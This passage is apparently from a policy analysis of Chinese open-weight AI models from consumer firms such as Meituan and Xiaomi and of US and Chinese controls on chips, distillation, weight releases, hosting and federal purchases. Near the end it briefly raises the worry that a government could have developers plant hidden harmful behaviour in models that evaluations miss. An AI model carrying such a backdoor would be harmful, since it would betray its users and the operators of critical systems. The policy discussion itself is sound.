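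Much less is known about how carefully these companies test their models. The reviews by CAISI, AISI, Irregular and SaferAI described above cover models from Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot, so they can't show whether Meituan's LongCat or Xiaomi's MiMo would help an attacker as readily. They also don't show whether Meituan, Xiaomi, Ant or Tencent check for dangerous abilities or follow a published safety framework. It would be wrong to assume either that these companies neglect such tests or that their models are safe.

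Consumer companies' precautions can be compared with those of specialist AI labs. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models that are best at exploiting security flaws. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's scores on two cyber tests and delayed releasing its weights for two weeks. Meituan published LongCat-2.0's weights six days after launching the model. A delay alone doesn't show that a company used the time for safety testing. LongCat-2.0 also scored far lower on general tests than the best open models, so Meituan may have had fewer dangerous capabilities to test for.

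The consumer companies could matter most if the specialist labs became more cautious. Suppose each developer has a model with a dangerous new ability and a 90% chance of withholding the model, independently of the others. The chance that at least one publishes is then 41% for the five Chinese specialist labs, 52% if Xiaomi and Ant join them, and 61% with Tencent and Alibaba as well. Restraint is hard to maintain for the same reason that open models are hard to suppress, which is that the least cautious developer can publish whatever the others do. These numbers are only illustrative, since the developers' decisions aren't really independent, and a company whose models lag on cyber skills adds nothing to the risk at the frontier.

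Price is a more immediate concern. Attackers seem to favour cheap models that are good enough, and Xiaomi sells MiMo-V2.6-Flash for $0.14 per million input tokens. If DeepSeek tightened the restrictions on its service, an attacker might switch to a model like Xiaomi's, provided it was capable and permissive enough.

Unlike Z.ai, Xiaomi has more than a billion connected devices in use, and a model that helped criminals break into them would damage its main business. This gives Xiaomi a strong motive to test the models it releases, but outsiders would need published results to know whether it does.

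## What governments have done, and what they can do

A government can act when a developer gets chips, trains on another model's outputs, or publishes its model's weights, and when someone hosts the model or buys the resulting product. Most American measures so far concern chips and government purchases, and only Beijing can stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights.

The last column of the table covers a company like Meituan, which says it trains on Chinese chips and earns its money from something other than models.

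| Stage | Measure | Status | Effect on a company like Meituan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | US limits on renting advanced chips abroad | Released 16 November 2026, due to take effect on 19 November | None, unless it also rents American chips |
| Outputs | US advisory on distillation | Published September 2026, advice only | None |
| Outputs | US bill to punish improper distillation | Proposed April 2026 | Possible sanctions if it distils American models |
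| Release | Chinese export controls on advanced models | Draft of October 2026, with registration already compulsory | A licence for models above certain thresholds |
| Hosting | Chinese controls on running models overseas | Part of the same draft | A licence for covered models that it runs abroad |
| Purchase | US order removing DeepSeek from federal systems | In force since July 2026 | None, because it names only DeepSeek |
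| Purchase | Ban on Chinese models in US federal systems and contracts | Recommended November 2026 | Covered, but with few sales to lose |

### Chips

American rules stop companies headquartered in China from buying the most advanced AI chips, but until recently those companies could rent time on the same chips in other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips as data centres there sold computing power to China. A 2023 rule banned shipments to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not make clear whether renting out a chip's computing power counted.

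On 16 November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released an interim final rule, which takes effect while the public is still commenting on it. Suppliers need a licence if they know that covered chips are going to a data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the rule applies worldwide and covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese parents. It can also cover chips already installed abroad if a data centre later takes on a large Chinese customer. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates the limit to about 750 Nvidia H100s and says operators that already have such customers get 90 days to obtain a licence.

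That is too few chips to pretrain a large model in a reasonable time. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro needed roughly 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations. If each H100 manages a third of its 10¹⁵ operations a second, 750 of them would need

$$\frac{6.8\times10^{24}}{750\times10^{15}\times\tfrac{1}{3}}\approx 2.7\times10^{7}\ \text{seconds}$$

or about 315 days. Reinforcement learning would also slow down a lot. At $2 per chip-hour, the $2.62 million that Xiaomi reported spending on this stage for MiMo-V2.6-Pro buys 1.3 million chip-hours, or 73 days on 750 chips. Xiaomi finished the practice attempts in under six days. A company could try to spread the work over several small data centres, but the rule counts linked centres together if they share computing resources or workloads.

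It is unclear whether Xiaomi rents chips abroad, so the rule may not slow it down. The rule doesn't affect LongCat-2.0 if Meituan used only Chinese chips, as the company says. Washington would then be able to affect Meituan's training only indirectly, by limiting how many good chips Chinese suppliers can make. American controls on chipmaking machines do this, and the November rule adds tighter checks on chip factories and on the companies that package and test chips. But a Chinese developer that can no longer rent Nvidia chips has more reason to buy Huawei's, and each large customer helps Huawei improve its software. For the next year or so, Huawei's limited output probably matters more than these gains.

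The licence requirement exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social networks use to choose what each customer sees. This especially helps consumer companies like Meituan and Xiaohongshu, which, unlike DeepSeek and Moonshot, need such systems for their main businesses. But the same chips could also train language models, and an American regulator would have to rely on a foreign data centre's records to find out.

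The rule may also face a legal challenge. BIS used to advise that its regulations did not cover selling computing capacity, because the seller ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule already banned these rentals. A data centre that followed the earlier advice would have a decent argument in court.

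Another American tool is the Entity List, which names companies that American suppliers can't ship to without a licence. Z.ai is on it under its older name, Zhipu. The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026) reported in June that an interagency committee had approved DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies for the list in 2025, but the administration held off to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. Listing restricts what a company can buy but doesn't stop it from publishing models. Z.ai released GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight hacking model at the time, while on the list.

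The list could hurt Xiaomi far more than Z.ai because Xiaomi's phones run Google's Android software and many contain chips from the American company Qualcomm. In January 2021, the Defense Department put Xiaomi on a different list, of alleged Chinese military companies, but a federal judge blocked the decision two months later. Companies that earn their money from other businesses can afford to give models away, but those businesses also give a foreign government more to threaten. Meituan is less exposed because it mostly sells meals and local services in China.

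### Training on American models

The American government has mostly left AI companies to defend their own models against distillation. A September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, imposes no duties or penalties. It recommends that American developers look for suspicious accounts, share information about them, and "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. A legitimate customer whom a developer wrongly suspected would also get worse answers, without knowing why.

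The official text lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after DeepSeek had released both models. The agencies may have meant later updates to V3, but then their dates are wrong. They also list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot used, although anyone can download that model's weights from OpenAI. Neither point disproves the main accusation, which is about fake accounts and closed models, but a government that wanted to impose sanctions would need a more careful record.

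Congress has considered the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would have the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy American models, then consider putting them on the Entity List or using emergency economic powers against them (The Straits Times, *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, April). The law would not need to distinguish between specialist labs and consumer companies. Xiaomi was not in the September advisory, but Anthropic accused it of distilling Claude soon afterwards, so it could become a target if the government accepted the accusation. Emergency powers can block payments and freeze property as well as stop exports, and Xiaomi has many payments and assets that could be affected because it sells phones in most of the world.

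China's government denies that its companies have done anything wrong. In July China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) accused American officials of stigmatising Chinese companies on groundless pretexts, after some had threatened investigations and sanctions. Sanctions for distillation would therefore bring retaliation, which may be one reason Washington has so far issued only advice.

### Publishing the weights

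Washington can restrict American developers' releases, but it has no such power over Xiaomi or Moonshot. It briefly used this power in June, when it told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its Fable and Mythos models. According to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. The government lifted the limits on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards.

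Beijing has encouraged open releases. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan, published in August 2025, aims for more than 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It also calls for open-source projects with international influence and suggests that universities give students credit for open-source work. The plan does not require companies to publish their model weights.

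The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China see a more deliberate strategy. Their report quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who recommend cheap exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", meaning that foreign users should find it hard to leave. The committees also say that leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with help from state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. This fairly describes the finances of some specialist labs, but it fits Xiaomi and Meituan less well, because they can fund models from their phone and food delivery businesses. The researchers' advice also doesn't prove what individual companies intend.

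By the summer of 2026, China's Commerce Ministry was reconsidering overseas access to the country's most advanced AI models. In meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, officials discussed limiting access to both closed and open models, including unreleased ones. People familiar with the talks told Reuters that any limits might apply only to future models. Officials also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as an offence under the national security law.

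On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's export-control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. It would ban some exports outright. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* lists the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defence or critical infrastructure. It would require licences for other advanced models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that this covers weights, source code, architecture and training techniques if the model meets any one of three conditions:

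- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten on some measure, such as overall performance, safety, training efficiency or number of calls from users.

Meituan's and Xiaomi's models fall well short of the first two limits. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 took roughly 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the limit, and has 1.6 trillion parameters. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro took fewer operations and has fewer parameters. In October, ChinaTalk counted only four Chinese models with at least 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8.

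The ranking condition might cover Xiaomi and Meituan anyway. Each has had a model among the three most used on OpenRouter, though Meituan's was free at the time. The draft doesn't say which rankings count, so a company that gives away enough tokens could bring its model under export control. Xiaomi and Meituan may also soon pass 2 trillion parameters. Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

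Reports differ on how broad the licensing rule is. The Straits Times says it applies to models trained on "important data", which Chinese regulators define as information whose leak could endanger national security or the economy. ChinaTalk and KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* mention the size and ranking conditions but not that requirement. If the Straits Times is right, many ordinary commercial models would be exempt.

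China's proposed export controls exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. For other exports that involve open-source development, the government promises automatic licences, which let the exporter proceed after registering, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The ministries seem to want to keep the open-source strategy while gaining a way to interrupt it. A company about to publish a very large model would have to tell the government first, and the government could stop approving registrations automatically.

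Registration began immediately, before the ministries had considered comments on the rest of the draft. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the catalogue. The form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases. On 4 November, 19 days after registration began, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the largest open releases so far, with 2.8 trillion parameters. The new system did not prevent this release, whether or not Moonshot registered. The exemption for public technology also gives companies a reason to publish before the final rule applies.

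### Hosting

An American ban on hosting Chinese models would affect far more people than a ban on downloading them, because few users can run a model like LongCat-2.0 on their own machines. Regulators could enforce a hosting ban against the hosts, which are identifiable companies. It would not stop people from running small models themselves, since a 4-billion-parameter Qwen runs on a decent laptop.

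None of the American measures described here stops a private host from running Chinese weights. The Straits Times reports that Z.ai offers its models through American cloud services such as Amazon's, even though it is on the Entity List.

Under the Chinese draft, running a covered model overseas would count as a technology export, although a Chinese company using its own infrastructure there could get an automatic licence. This could complicate Moonshot's agreements with American hosts, since Moonshot's models are above the size limit. The rule would matter less for a model that is already public under the MIT licence, like Xiaomi's, because an American host can download the weights without asking Xiaomi, and technology already in the public domain is exempt.

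Washington could obstruct an agreement between Moonshot and a cloud company by forbidding the cloud company to pay, and Beijing could do so by refusing Moonshot permission to deploy its model. Weights that a company releases without asking for payment are harder for either government to stop.

### Purchase

The American government has gone furthest in restricting its own purchases. On 24 July, the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove them from their systems, but it did not publish the order until 20 October. The order also covers DeepSeek's affiliates, as well as products that other companies developed using "DeepSeek implementations", according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek.

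Contractors whose contracts contain certain clauses must check whether they or their subcontractors supplied or used DeepSeek products under those contracts, and must report any they find within three business days, according to the Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that agencies had 60 days from the removal order to ask for an exception. That period ended on 22 September, four weeks before contractors could read the public notice.

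The Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence have issued their own orders against DeepSeek. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) says the civilian order is broader because it also covers products developed with DeepSeek's technology.

Nobody seems sure what that wording covers. It could include programs that send requests to DeepSeek's model, models that other companies built on DeepSeek's weights, or any software that a programmer wrote with DeepSeek's help. Meituan adapted DeepSeek's attention design for LongCat but trained its own weights. A very broad reading might include LongCat too, but that reading would also endanger American models whose makers borrowed the published method.

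The reasons for the order apply mainly to DeepSeek's own service. According to CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, the concerns are that DeepSeek stores data on servers in China, where security laws give the government wide access, and collects personal information from people who open accounts. An agency that runs the weights on an American server sends DeepSeek no such data. Tamindir's *DeepSeek, ABD Devlet Kurumlarında Yasaklandı* (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, thinks the order also covers American-hosted copies and calls that excessive. The government could still worry about behaviour that DeepSeek trained into the model, but that would be a separate concern from data collection and storage.

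DeepSeek is the only Chinese developer named in the order, so a federal agency that replaced it with Kimi, Qwen or MiMo would comply. Lawmakers have proposed broader rules:

| Proposal | What it would do |
|---|---|
| No Adversarial AI Act (introduced June 2025) | Bar agencies from using AI from companies tied to the Chinese Communist Party or other foreign adversaries, unless they get approval |
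| Amendment on an "AI functional bill of materials" (June 2026) | Add rules on such a list to Defense Department contracts |
| House committees' recommendations (November 2026) | Ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure |

MeriTalk's *Congress Moves to Block CCP-Linked AI From US Agencies* reports that the act has sponsors from both parties and would also create a regularly updated database of AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The House committees made 12 recommendations. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* adds that the committees want to bar spending federal cybersecurity grants on Chinese models.

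These proposals would cover Meituan and Xiaomi because they are Chinese, whatever chips they use. They would barely affect the two companies, since neither is known to sell models to American federal contractors. The contractors would bear the burden, because so many derivative models have a Chinese base that a contractor could easily be using one under another name.

A bill of materials, which lists the models and other components inside a product, could help with that. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, Bynum's proposed change to a defence bill, would direct the Defense Department to include bills of materials in its contracting rules. The House committees also have a group of recommendations on the same problem, under the heading "Know What Is Running".

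The accuracy of such a list depends on what suppliers know and admit. Cursor's maker did not at first tell the public that it had built its coding model on Kimi. A company that bought a model from a supplier might not know its origin, and testing the weights can't reliably reveal it. Buyers would still learn more than they do now, and a supplier that signed a false list could face penalties for fraud. The list would also be cheaper than a ban on Chinese models, which would need something like it anyway.

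### Choices outside the United States and China

Other governments have restricted DeepSeek. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked it on their computers in February 2025. Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies* (2026) reports that Belgium, Italy and Taiwan prohibit officials from using it, and that Canada, the Czech Republic, India and the Netherlands restrict its use by civil servants.

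Singapore took another approach when it built its national language model on Qwen, and American policy gives other countries a reason to do the same. When Anthropic shut off Fable and Mythos in June because of an order about nationality, customers around the world lost access. A government that had downloaded an open model would have kept it. If Beijing's draft controls stopped future releases, existing users would still have the old weights but would need to find better models elsewhere. A country that wants independence therefore needs to be able to switch between American, Chinese and other open models, but there are currently few good ones from outside the US and China.

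### Huawei and the case for acting early

The case for restricting Chinese models rests heavily on the experience with Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese telecoms equipment makers. The chairmen's foreword to the House committees' report says the House intelligence committee warned about both companies in 2012. Carriers, mostly small and rural, kept buying the equipment because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it. DJI's cheap drones spread similarly among police departments, farmers and power companies before the government restricted new foreign-made drones in December 2025.

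The chairmen expect AI models to be harder to remove than radio equipment. An inspector can find a radio on a tower, but a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it in a product that other companies build into their own. Each copy keeps some of the original's training and behaviour. If the government waits until a serious problem appears, nobody will know where all the copies are.

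Models are harder to trace than radios, but they are usually cheaper to replace once found. Replacing a radio means buying new equipment and sending a crew to install it, while replacing a model mostly means changing software and testing the new version. DoorDash expects a model replacement to take six months at most.

A Huawei customer also depends on the manufacturer for updates and spare parts. A company that has downloaded a model's weights needs neither, and the developer can't switch the model off. But the company may lose access to future versions. The committees point out that newer Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate, and that Beijing has considered limiting overseas access. A business that has built its products around Qwen could find that the best new Qwen is closed, expensive or unavailable. This has already partly happened with Qwen 4, though customers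 can move to Kimi, MiMo or an American model. Losing future versions would be a nuisance for most companies, but a serious problem if no other open model were good enough.

The committees' security argument is harder to test. They warn that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. Uren calls this part of the report "a bit handwavy" and points out that hidden risks can exist in any AI system. That complaint about the evidence is reasonable, but Chinese developers also answer to a government that could secretly ask them to plant harmful behaviour, and a buyer can't rule this out by inspecting the weights. Even without an example of sabotage, this is a good reason to keep the models out of software that controls a power grid, but a much weaker reason to stop a company from using one to summarise customer complaints.

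### The case for competing instead

Uren argues that the United States should build a good open-weight alternative instead of only making Chinese models harder to use. American companies choose Chinese models for their price, performance and flexibility, and a ban provides none of these. The committees largely accept this, and their second finding is that the country lacks a competitive open-weight model at the price and performance the market demands.

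According to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, a proposed national open-weight initiative would provide public computing power, shared evaluation facilities, and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training. The government accuses Chinese developers of training on those models without permission. Lawful access would presumably give American open developers that permission. OpenAI and Anthropic might well refuse or want payment, because they would be helping to train free competitors.

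The cost looks manageable compared with that of the Huawei programme. By a rough estimate, the computing to pretrain LongCat-2.0 cost $84 million, so $5 billion would pay for about 60 such runs. A good model costs considerably more, because developers also pay for staff, failed runs, reinforcement learning and data. If the full cost were ten times as high, $5 billion would still pay for about six models.

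Money alone may not be enough. Amazon has plenty, but its Ergo model is weaker than the best Chinese open model and costs more to use than Xiaomi's. A public programme would have to release a new model every few months, since most open models fall behind that quickly. It would also have to persuade companies to use its models. Without updates, even a well-funded release would soon have few users, like Meituan's LongCat-2.0 now that people have to pay for it.

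American open models would also help Chinese developers, who could download and build on them. This weakens the argument that the initiative would widen the American lead, but it is no reason to avoid publishing the models if the goal is to give American companies a choice. Strong American open models can reduce dependence on China, but they would be as easy for criminals to misuse as Chinese ones.

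A broad American ban on Chinese models would do little to discourage the consumer companies that release them, and American businesses would pay more for the same work. Airbnb and DoorDash have paid Chinese developers nothing for their models, so barring the two companies from using them would take no revenue from Alibaba. Moonshot would lose more, because programmers abroad pay for access to its models. Xiaomi would lose some foreign users but could keep publishing, and Meituan would hardly be affected.

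The two sides are closer than they sound. In July the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee wrote to DoorDash that federal policy should scrutinise reliance on Chinese models and strengthen American ones, with "appropriately tailored safeguards" for sensitive uses. In practice the two sides disagree about how wide the limits should be and how soon they should start. Limits on Chinese models in federal systems and critical infrastructure seem worth having now, because the possible damage is large and the buyers are few. Extending them to ordinary businesses before there is a comparable American model would raise costs for an uncertain gain in security.

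Both governments also have reasons to worry about the misuse of open models. China's commerce ministry justified its draft controls partly by the danger of AI that writes and modifies malicious code by itself, and American agencies describe GLM-5.3 in similar terms. KSL reports that the two countries have made progress on a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Notification would come after an incident, when the weights might already be on thousands of computers. An agreement to test models before publication for the ability to write malicious code would do more to prevent incidents, and it would have to bind Xiaomi and Meituan as well as Z.ai.
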